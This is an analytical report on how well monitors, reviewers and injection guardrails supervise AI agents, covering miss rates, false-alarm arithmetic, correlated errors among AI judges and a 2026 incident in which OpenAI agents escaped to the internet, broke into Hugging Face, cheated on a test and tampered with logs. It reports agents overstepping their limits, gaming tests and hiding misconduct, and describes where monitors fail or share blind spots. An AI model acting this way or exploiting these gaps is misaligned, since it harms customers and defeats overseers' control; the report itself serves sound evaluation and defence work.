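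Auto mode also shows that adding a second stage to a cascade can make it miss more overreach. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of real overreach and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower check cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overreach missed to 17%. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up a code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

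Auto-review's 90.3% and auto mode's 83% aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI generated its cases while Anthropic collected its own from real sessions. The 0.9% figure is valid only if users were right to approve those requests, which is doubtful because people approve them so readily. Trębacz and colleagues also report that the injection figure drops to 90.2% when it includes attacks that delete or tamper with data, though they consider most of the additional misses minor.

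Results are much worse in much harder cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which things the agent was allowed to change sat right beside things it wasn't. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%. The reviewer never examined some of these, but even in the category it is supposed to check, it missed 70.3% of unauthorised actions. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the result is weak evidence of how auto mode performs on an average day. It suggests, though, that a retailer with many customers of the same name should expect a miss rate above 17%.

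Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection comparison from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against the same models without it, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. There was more for a reviewer to catch with GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Auto-review also keeps the sandbox on, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the reviewer. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

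The practical alternative to a model reviewer is often a tired person clicking "approve". In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the person approved, while people blocked six that auto mode allowed. Anthropic also reports that people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level. This suggests that repeated requests wear people down, but it is weak evidence about how well a careful employee would review a few emails a day.

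Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

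### When the reviewer and the agent share a blind spot

Many of these reviewers come from the same developer as the agent, and often from the same model family. Models with similar training may make similar mistakes. If the agent takes "clean up the old records" as permission to delete them, a reviewer from the same family may well read it the same way. The objection is more worrying if the agent deliberately hides misconduct, because a copy of the same model might choose not to report it.

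There is some indirect evidence for the milder version. Vaughan (2026), a software blogger, cites GitHub code review data in which AI products comment systematically less on code from the same product than on code from a competitor's. He argues that Auto-review has the same weakness because its reviewer and the agent belong to one model family. But fewer comments could also mean fewer pointless ones, and reviewing code isn't the same as deciding whether to allow a command. The cases auto mode missed are also suggestive, because the reviewer misjudged what the user had agreed to, which is often what the agent had misjudged. But people find this hard to judge too, so the shared error needn't come from shared training.

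OpenAI's main reply is that the agent and the reviewer have different jobs. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent under pressure to finish its task may treat an approval step as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should go ahead. They also found that more powerful models were better at spotting risk and working out what the user wanted. On this view, replacing a strong reviewer with a weaker but more independent one could make supervision worse. One of the researchers behind OpenAI's internal monitor has accepted that the concern is real, and says the company also runs other monitors, including older models, on the same trajectories.

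This is a reasonable answer for overreach, which is most of what OpenAI has found so far, but it works less well for deliberate concealment. Older models from the same company still share much of its data and methods. Trębacz and colleagues themselves warn that Auto-review isn't a defence against scheming, because a model that hides its intentions can make a request that looks harmless.

Several models can also agree and still be wrong. Snowflake had three reasoning models independently review every trajectory to check its detector, and people reviewed the cases on which the models disagreed. This was a sensible use of people's time, but if all three models made the same mistake on a case, no person would have reviewed it.

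A deployer can have one company's model review an agent built on another's, which a developer may be reluctant to do. A reviewer that reads text works with any company's agent, so a retailer whose agent runs on an OpenAI model could have a Claude model review it, or the reverse. Their errors would probably overlap less than those of two models from the same company, though they may still be related.

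### Products, in-house systems and experiments

Claude Code and Codex both include reviewers whose rules companies can adapt. A retailer's programmers could use one today, but neither covers the retailer's support agent, because that agent runs in the retailer's own harness.

Snowflake's detector would fit the support agent better. Snowflake designed it to catch both agents that overreach and employees who misuse them, and gives the example of an agent that includes restricted financial data in its answer to a support request. So far Snowflake uses the detector only in-house, on about 18,000 trajectories a day from its own agents, and has announced a customer preview without a firm date. It also plans to combine the results with signals from OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, a service that runs automated safety reviews without OpenAI keeping the customer's content.

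OpenAI's staged system is also in-house, and no deployer could reproduce all of it with a rented model. Some customers of OpenAI's most capable models get an adapted version. NDTV Profit reports that this version can pause a conversation where the service supports it and alert the company's own security team, but doesn't routinely refer cases to OpenAI's staff. A retailer that turned on the alerts would need someone to respond to them.

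Probes for agent misconduct are still experimental, even though OpenAI runs them every day, because nobody has published how much misconduct they catch. A retailer with an open-weight model could add its own probes, but it would first have to collect and label hundreds of examples of its agent misbehaving. It would have to repeat that work whenever it changed models.

The retailer could build a basic trajectory reviewer fairly quickly. Before each email goes out, a second rented model would read the ticket, the customer record, the refund policy and the draft, and hold the email if something didn't match. This adds one model call and perhaps a few seconds per ticket. The retailer couldn't judge how well the reviewer works from Anthropic's 17% or OpenAI's 90.3%, since both come from coding. To find out, it would have to plant faulty drafts in the queue, as it could to test its employees.

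## Whether good test results hold up in use

An injection guardrail or trajectory reviewer can do well in a test and still give the retailer's staff more false alarms than they can handle. Much of the gap arises because bad cases are far rarer in ordinary work than in test collections, so a larger share of the alarms are false. The rest comes from changes after the test, including changes in the attackers and the agent.

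### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on the detector's recall r, its false-positive rate f and the share of bad cases p. Out of N actions, Np are bad, and the detector catches rNp of them. The other N(1 − p) are harmless, and it flags fN(1 − p) of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels N:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

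Suppose the retailer's agents take one million actions in a year and 100 of them are bad. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 of the bad actions. It also raises 9,999 false alarms by flagging 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, so its precision is about 0.9%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to about 8%. Raising recall to 100% while leaving the false-positive rate at 1% raises precision only from 0.9% to about 1%.

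The table shows the precision of a detector with 90% recall.

| Share of bad actions | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

A vendor can measure a detector's recall and false-positive rate, but its precision, the share of flagged cases that are actually bad, also depends on how common bad actions are in the deployment, which the deployer rarely knows. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go beyond their instructions, the best detector caught 95.4% of bad cases and flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. *StepShield* puts the detector's precision at about 60% by assuming that 8.1% of cases are bad, a share it describes as realistic. If one case in 1,000 were bad, precision would be about 1.7%.

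Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, or area under the curve, which does not reflect this problem because it stays the same however rare the bad cases are. The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki tested a detector with a respectable AUC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks. They also audited eleven evaluations of similar detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test material, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

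A detector with low precision can still be useful. If someone needs a minute to check each alarm, the 10,089 alarms in the first example take about 168 hours a year, which a large retailer might accept to catch 90 leaks. A false alarm matters even less when it only makes the agent try a safer route, as in Claude Code's auto mode. But if every alarm delays a customer's refund, the same detector is much harder to justify.

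A deployer can also raise precision by checking fewer actions. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where bad cases are more common. Suppose 20,000 of the million actions are emails to new addresses, and these include 80 of the 100 bad actions. Checking only those emails with the original detector would produce 72 correct flags and about 199 false ones, a precision of about 27%. The other 20 bad actions would go unchecked.

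### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

A review Snowflake published in October 2026 gives an example from real work. The company ran its trajectory reviewer on a fixed snapshot of internal data, and people then examined 610 sessions it had flagged. They looked at the original request, the agent's actions, any evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

They confirmed 21 of the sessions as detections and classified 561 as authorised engineering or security work. Two more were candidate detections, and 26 needed more context. Precision was about 3.4% if none of these 28 unresolved sessions was a true detection, and about 8% if all were.

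Most of the false alarms involved legitimate work that looks like an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence in its verdict could replace knowing what the person was allowed to do. The retailer would have the same difficulty with an agent that opens 30 customer records in a row, which could be data theft or the start of a product recall.

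This is Snowflake's own count, and like OpenAI's alert figures it does not measure missed cases, because it includes only sessions the detector had flagged. Snowflake warns against treating the result as the detector's accuracy in production, partly because the detector chose the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard.

A separate trial by Snowflake gave more encouraging results. It used about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff as a control group, and the detector flagged three people. One case was real: an agent had terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two were doing software development that resembled network mapping. In daily use, the detector flags fewer than 0.2% of about 18,000 trajectories, so staff would have fewer than 36 to review each day. Snowflake credits information about roles and authorised work with reducing false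 alerts. Three flags are too few to establish the detector's precision, but a security team can handle a few dozen alerts a day.

### A benchmark of 17 monitors

Companies that test monitors on their own data can't easily compare them with anyone else's. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi made such a comparison possible by running 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. The transcripts cover two threats: users who divide a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent, and prompt injections that the agent encounters in tool results.

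The benchmark measures whether and when a monitor flags a harmful transcript. A flag counts as timely if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and before the tool call that carries out the harmful goal. The researchers allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. The table gives results for four of the monitors, all running on Google's Gemma 4 model.

| What the monitor judges | Divided requests: AUC | Caught | Caught in time | Injection: AUC | Caught | Caught in time |
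|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | – | – |
| The agent's latest action, in context | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Suspicious quotes picked out by a first model | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The monitor that judged the whole conversation was the best at ranking divided requests but almost useless on injections. Every transcript in the injection set contains a malicious instruction, which the agent ignored in the harmless ones, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction flags harmless and harmful transcripts alike. The whole-conversation monitor gave 63% of the harmless transcripts its highest possible score, so no threshold could bring its false alarm rate down to 10%. Asking the same model to judge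 the agent's latest action instead raised the AUC from 0.521 to 0.985.

The retailer should therefore judge a reviewer on whether it can tell an agent that read the kettle ticket from one that obeyed it. Guard models, which are trained to recognise forbidden content, also did worse on injections. Llama Guard 4's AUC fell from 0.913 on divided requests to 0.803 on injections, and Qwen3Guard's fell from 0.897 to 0.634. Neither model has a category for an agent that follows an instruction its user never gave.

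When users divided their requests, the monitors were much worse at timing their flags than at detecting harm. Even the best monitor raised its first flag at the right time in only about half of the harmful transcripts. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, usually when the agent was preparing something that might have been innocent. An early flag can still prevent harm, so the timing score understates how useful these monitors are. But a company that stopped its agents at every such flag would interrupt a lot of legitimate preparation.

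The published timing figures also somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers chose each threshold after seeing the results, while a deployer has to choose one in advance. When Pramod and colleagues set thresholds on separate harmless transcripts, the monitor that judged actions in context caught 21.4% of the divided requests in time instead of 43.3%, and its false-positive rate was 13% instead of 10%. The same problem is larger in deployment, and here it appeared even though the new transcripts came from the same collection.

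A 10% false-positive rate is far too high for most uses. It would send 100 of the retailer's 1,000 daily tickets to a person and produce 1,800 false alarms on Snowflake's 18,000 daily trajectories. Pramod and colleagues report that five of six core combinations of monitor and threat on Gemma had no usable threshold at a 2% false-positive rate.

The benchmark has other limits. A single Gemma model wrote all the agents' continuations and simulated the tool results, so the transcripts may be more uniform than real work. Language models also labelled the message where harm began in the divided requests, and two models labelling the same 40 transcripts chose exactly the same message 67.5% of the time. The transcripts are fixed, so a good score doesn't show that a monitor would withstand a deliberate adversary. The benchmark is better evidence about which monitor designs to avoid than about how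 much any of them would catch at the retailer.

### Reading a figure from a fixed test

A fixed test uses attacks written before the defence was in place. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences which score well on such tests do much worse against attackers who adapt to the defence.

If a vendor claims 95% recall on a fixed collection, the retailer should therefore take it as the share of known attacks the product catches. That figure is useful because many attackers reuse old wording, but it is a poor guide to how the product handles someone who keeps revising a ticket until it works. A more useful figure comes from tests where the testers could see which attempts failed and try again, and is reported with the number of tries they had. Anthropic and Gray Swan publish success rates within 15 attempts, which are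 closer to this than a single recall figure.

Test results should hold up better in use when nobody is trying to fool the monitor. Customers don't reword their complaints to set off a filter, so a false-positive rate measured on the retailer's own tickets should hold up reasonably well until the tickets change. An agent that overreaches usually isn't trying to deceive its reviewer either. Anthropic's 52 real cases of overreach are therefore a better guide to ordinary use than 52 old prompt injections would be, although an agent that keeps looking for a way around a block can start to resemble an attacker.

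A fixed test can also overstate how well a detector works when nobody is attacking the detector. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 collections of malicious and harmless text. When he tested them the usual way, on held-back examples from the same collections, one classifier reached an AUC of 0.996. When he trained on all but one collection and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each collection, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

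The classifiers had partly learned to recognise where a text came from. If every email in the training data comes from one harmless archive, a classifier can do well by treating anything that looks like that archive as safe. The retailer's tickets come from none of these collections, so the lower figure is the better guide to performance on them. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, but his result has some credibility because it makes his own classifiers look worse.

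### Why results go out of date

Even a test on the retailer's own tickets covers only the agent as it was in the week of the test. If the retailer later gives the agent a tool for issuing vouchers, a detector trained on the old tools will have had no examples of voucher calls and may flag them as suspicious or ignore them.

Abbasi and colleagues measured this effect by hiding tool names that their detectors had seen in training. When fewer than about half of the tool calls involved familiar tools, the detectors' ranking reversed. A retailer that chose the detector that performed best on its old tools could therefore end up with one of the worst on its new ones. Randomly hiding some tool information during training largely prevented the reversal, so a buyer can reasonably ask whether the vendor does this.

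Performance fell further when the benchmark changed. None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one collection of agent sessions could rank the sessions in another better than chance. One of these designs reached an AUC of 0.996 when they trained and tested it within the second collection. AlignmentCheck, a language-model monitor from Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit, reached 0.930 on the second collection without being trained on either. General models may therefore work better on unfamiliar sessions than small trained detectors. But if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 9.6% of the sessions AlignmentCheck flagged would be hijacked ones.

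Activation probes have a similar weakness. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, and the team had to change the probes' design and train them on more varied material. An agent's context grows with every tool result, so a probe that works on the first few steps may not work on the fiftieth.

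Replacing the agent's model can lower a detector's precision even if the detector works exactly as before. In Anthropic's coding tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded about a twelfth as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. After such an upgrade, a reviewer that looks for successful hijackings would find far fewer of them but raise about as many false alarms, so its precision would fall even though the retailer was safer. The new model's explanations and order of tool use may also differ, which could change recall and the false-positive rate.

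Researchers have paid little attention to how long test results last. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and found only 14 mainly concerned with validity over time, compared with 105 on behaviour. The paper argues that organisations should renew their evidence after deployment as an agent's memory, software and workflows change.

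### Whether several layers make up for weak ones

Defenders of imperfect detectors often recommend using several together, but how much this helps depends on how often the detectors miss the same attacks. If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, 10% still get through.

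A small blind spot shared by every layer is enough to remove most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose none of three layers can recognise 5% of attacks, and each independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each layer then misses about 10% of attacks overall. Together they miss slightly more than 5%, about 50 times the 0.1% expected if all their misses were independent.

Layers also add false alarms. If any of three layers can hold an action, and each independently flags 1% of harmless actions, together they flag about 3%. In the million-action example, false alarms would rise from 9,999 to about 29,700. Even with a combined recall of 99.9%, precision would fall from 0.9% to about 0.3%.

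The best evidence on shared errors comes from language models that judge text, and it counts against assuming independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two sets of instructions each, choose the better of two responses. They converted the correlation between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

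n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.206, the result is about 3.5. The formula describes how much statistical information the panel provides and doesn't directly predict how many attacks a set of layers would miss.

Models from different companies still made many of the same errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap within a company, however, so a reviewer from another developer may still help somewhat. Both papers found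 more overlap among the more accurate models. Combining strong models with weaker open-weight ones gave more independent evidence, but a majority vote of the three strong models alone was more accurate on the main test.

Putting a cheap judge before an expensive one has the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested how well Jev grades answers against written criteria. Jev is a fast classifier of the type Snowflake plans to use in its detector. Ordinary language models repeated 96% of the errors Jev made most confidently, whereas about 50% would be expected if the errors were independent. Combining the two saved a lot of money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

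Kramár and colleagues got a better result by using a probe for the clear cases and a language model for the uncertain ones, which were fewer than 10% of the total. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probe reads internal activations while the language model reads text, which may be why their mistakes overlapped less. These four studies show that AI judges often make the same errors, but none tested the supervision of agents, so they don't measure how common shared errors are in a retailer's layers.

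Controls that work in different ways can still miss the same error if they lack the same information. A policy check and a trajectory reviewer would both approve the email to the wrong Ann Lee if they relied on the customer record the agent had selected. Connecting either control to the ticketing system's record of who signed in would help, but adding a third control that reads the same customer record wouldn't.

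### What evidence would settle the question

A convincing test would start with the deployer's own harmless work, because that determines the number of false alarms. By the rule of three, a detector has to process about 30,000 harmless actions without a false alarm to show that its false-positive rate is probably below 0.01%. The retailer can collect that many actions quickly by running the detector in a mode that only records its verdicts.

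Recall is harder to establish because real bad cases are rare. Independent testers could plant cases that the vendor hasn't seen, some honest mistakes and others attacks that the testers revise after each failure. With 400 planted cases, a measured recall of 90% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The result would apply only to the kinds of cases the testers thought of, so people would also have to read a random sample of sessions that the detector had not flagged.

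To test layered controls together, testers would have to run every control on the same cases and count the cases that get past all of the controls. Even accurate recall figures for each control can't provide this number. A vendor that sells several layers could publish it without revealing how any of them works.

The testers would then repeat the measurements after each change of model or tools and compare the results with the predictions from the original test. If precision and recall stayed close to those predictions for a year at several unrelated companies, buyers would have good reason to trust such tests. None of the studies discussed here follows a detector for that long.

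## Whether supervision acts in time and covers every agent

An accurate detector can't prevent a leak if it flags a customer's address only after the agent has emailed it, or if nobody connected the detector to that agent. A control's recall in a test is therefore a poor guide to the harm it prevents unless the retailer also knows when the control acts and which agents it covers.

### Before, during and after an action

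A check before an action makes the agent wait until a rule, a model or a person allows or blocks it. With an alert during the task, the agent keeps working while a monitor checks its activity, and a person or a program stops it if necessary. Review afterwards starts once the session is over, which is how OpenAI's internal monitor worked in March.

Partnership on AI recommends controls at several of these points because no single control catches every failure. How strong they need to be depends on the stakes, whether the action is reversible, and what the agent's design makes possible. For example, an agent that keeps memories between sessions and chooses its own tools can fail in ways that are harder to notice.

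For the support agent, the best moment to intervene depends on the harm.

| Harm | Check before the action | Alert during the task | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order history goes to the wrong Ann Lee | Can prevent it | Too late for that email | Can warn both customers |
| A hijacked agent copies customer records one by one all afternoon | May approve each query as normal | Can stop it partway | Can count the lost records |
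| The agent overwrites a customer's address | Can prevent it | Can limit how many it overwrites | Can restore the old address from a backup |
| The agent saves a stranger's instruction in its memory | Can prevent it if the check covers memory | Can remove it before the next ticket | Can remove it, perhaps after it has affected other tickets |

The slow copying is the case where a monitor that follows the whole task can do better than a check on each step. How much it saves depends on how fast the agent works and how long it keeps going:

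harmful actions before the stop = rate × (time to detect + time to respond + time to stop)

If the agent answers 1,000 tickets evenly over 24 hours, it sends about 42 emails an hour. Suppose it leaks something in every email, a monitor raises an alert after 15 minutes, and an employee opens the alert three minutes later. By then the agent has sent about 12 emails, and it will send more while the employee decides what to do. But if the agent can export the whole customer list with one query, only a check before the query runs could prevent the harm.

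### What blocking costs

Checking every action before it runs slows the agent and stops some harmless work. Suppose a check takes three seconds and wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, and the agent makes 20 tool calls per ticket. Checking every call adds a minute to each ticket. If the errors are independent, it also stops about 18% of harmless tickets at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰), or roughly 180 a day. Checking only the final email adds three seconds per ticket and stops about ten harmless tickets a day.

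An alert-only monitor with the same error rate wouldn't delay any of those customers, but if it judged every call, it would give the staff about 200 false alarms a day. Partnership on AI warns that a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm operators or miss critical failures, and that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

Stopping an agent halfway can also cause errors. If the agent has issued a refund and a control then blocks the email about it, the customer doesn't know she has been refunded, so she writes again, and another run of the agent may refund her a second time. The retailer needs a record of completed steps and someone to finish or reverse what the agent started.

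Given these costs, it makes sense to check in advance the few actions that are hard to undo, such as emails to new addresses and large exports. Alerts suit harm that builds up over many steps, and later review is enough for mistakes the retailer can correct cheaply.

### How long detection took in 2026

Several incidents at OpenAI show how long it can take to notice that an agent has exceeded its task. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach and the company's summary of that report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

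| What the agents did | When | Who noticed, and how | Time until noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | From 12 May; internet access by 26 May | An internal team saw some of the activity in late May | About two weeks after the first message |
| Took control of an internal OpenAI service | 26 June | A cybersecurity tool raised an alert on 27 June | About a day |
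| Accessed a Medicare portal | June | OpenAI learned of it in August | At least a month |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI connected it to its agents on 20 July | Up to five days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI |
| Targeted OpenAI's own research systems | 13–19 July | A cybersecurity tool raised an alert on 19 July | Up to six days |
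| Reached the internet from an isolated training run | September | OpenAI's misalignment monitors raised an alert | Within 15 minutes |

In July the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, which was running the agents. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's network, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident.

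Conventional security monitoring produced the alerts of 27 June and 19 July, which supports the case for extending existing tools to agents. But those tools detected the agents disturbing OpenAI's own systems, and did not alert OpenAI to the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening.

In September, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived. Business Today reports that the team could investigate while the training run was still under way. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune. The response was much better than in July, but the model had already reached the internet when the alert came, so the alert could only limit what happened next.

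The incidents in the table differ in kind, so the fall in detection times from weeks to minutes does not show a steady improvement. Any list like this also makes detection look faster than it is, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered.

### From an alert to a stop

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

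After the alert of 27 June, responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and saw that its agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The agents continued for another week, until their activity made the service fail on 4 July. After a second alert on 5 July, staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

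Better detection alone would not have fixed this. An internal team had seen the agents' messages in late May, but the leaders of the July response didn't understand their significance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company also first understood the later breach mainly as a security issue. A security team that finds a software flaw will fix it, but has less reason to ask why an agent was looking for one or whether the agent will look for another.

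OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas in June uncertainty allowed the test to continue. Diario TI reports that by late October the company was also working on software that would pause the activity automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. False alarms still keep OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for every kind of work.

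The retailer would have the same staffing problem on a smaller scale. If nobody is on duty at night, software could suspend the agent's email access after a serious alert and keep its drafts until someone arrives. A false alarm would delay the night's replies by a few hours. That is acceptable for most refund questions, but a customer who reports a stolen account overnight would need another way to reach a person.

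### OpenAI's replay of the July breach

OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring system by replaying the agents' recorded activity from July. According to The Tribune, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the real incident. OpenAI believes this would have given its responders time to stop them. In August, it had already claimed that the monitors it was using then would have given more than a day's warning.

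The replay is evidence that the agents' behaviour contained early signs that a monitor can recognise. The agents often wrote openly in their reasoning about attacking other systems and about whether they had permission. But the replay is much weaker evidence than a blind test, in which the monitor's builders don't know the cases beforehand.

While investigating the incident, OpenAI used hindsight to improve a monitor's recall on the types of behaviour involved. If those improvements carried over to the new system, which seems likely, the replay partly measured how well OpenAI had learned from the July incident, and the next one may look different.

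A replay of one harmful episode can't measure false alarms, and neither can a guardrail test that contains only attacks. The replay also ends with the alert, so it doesn't show how people would respond, which affects the outcome. In June, people investigated a real alert and let the agents continue.

It is also unclear when the 30 minutes began. OpenAI dates the agents' renewed internet access to 8 July and the first breach of Hugging Face to 11 July, at least 48 hours later. "More than 30 hours" is consistent with those dates, but is low enough that OpenAI may have counted from a later event. The starting point matters because an agent broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, on 9 July. An alert on 8 July could have prevented that break-in, but one late on 9 July might not have.

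In a blind test, outsiders would plant unfamiliar incidents in ordinary traffic without warning the staff on call, then measure how long it took someone to stop each agent. The lack of warning would test the responders as well as the software. If responders stopped 18 of 20 planted incidents before any harm, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 68% and 99%, but a buyer would still learn more from this test than from one replay.

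OpenAI says it also uses simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the monitors. These methods could come closer to a blind test, depending on who designs the cases. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. OpenAI considers it an open question how well measurements of its models' behaviour carry over to unfamiliar situations. The same doubt applies to a monitor it improved by studying a past incident.

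The September alert is better evidence in one respect, because it came during a live training run, but it is still a single success that OpenAI chose to describe.

### What METR and Redwood Research checked

METR and Redwood Research did two separate pieces of work at OpenAI, and neither was a full audit of its response to the breach.

In the first, they investigated the agents' behaviour. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their conclusion that the agents found a way to cheat on their test within four hours, worked together for days to get the cheating accepted, and tried to tamper with logs. This is valuable outside evidence about what the agents did. But the period excludes the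 warnings of May and June and ends six days before OpenAI's own alert, so the investigation can't establish whether staff should have acted sooner.

In the second piece of work, a pilot exercise between 21 July and 11 August, the researchers tried to estimate how much of its agent activity OpenAI monitored and to find out whether agents could in principle disable or avoid the monitoring. They concluded that the system had several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

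The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each group sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, before most of the expansion that OpenAI now describes, and they haven't verified OpenAI's repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive information from the broad summary given to the public. METR first announced that OpenAI had fixed all the flaws affecting its working safeguards, then corrected this on 29 October because one fix was unfinished.

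The verdict therefore neither shows that the current system is weak nor supports OpenAI's claims about it. Nobody outside the company has published a test of that system.

METR has called for outside investigators to get much deeper access after serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what investigators would need: complete transcripts, staff interviews, the ability to run the models involved, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. The transcripts and interviews would let them check when the first recognisable warning appeared and who knew about it. A narrower early investigation could still give the public the basic facts sooner.

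### Agents that nobody was watching

OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running in the evaluation where the July breach began, although the company was already using them on many of its most important training runs and most of its internal coding work. Their recall made no difference in July because they never received the agents' activity.

OpenAI had also left out other safeguards that its customers' agents have, including Auto-review and the filters against dangerous cyber requests. It reduced the safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do. This explains the missing filters but not the missing monitors, because a monitor that only observes an agent doesn't change what the agent can do.

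The unwatched setting was also especially dangerous. OpenAI later tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation, and found that using ChatGPT's harness and instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. A company that supervises 99% of its agents may have little protection if the remaining 1% have the fewest restrictions and the hardest tasks.

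Coverage figures also depend on what the company counts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in March, OpenAI said less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was unmonitored. METR and Redwood Research later estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring. The figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different traffic at different times, but the first would be badly misleading as a statement about all of OpenAI's agents.

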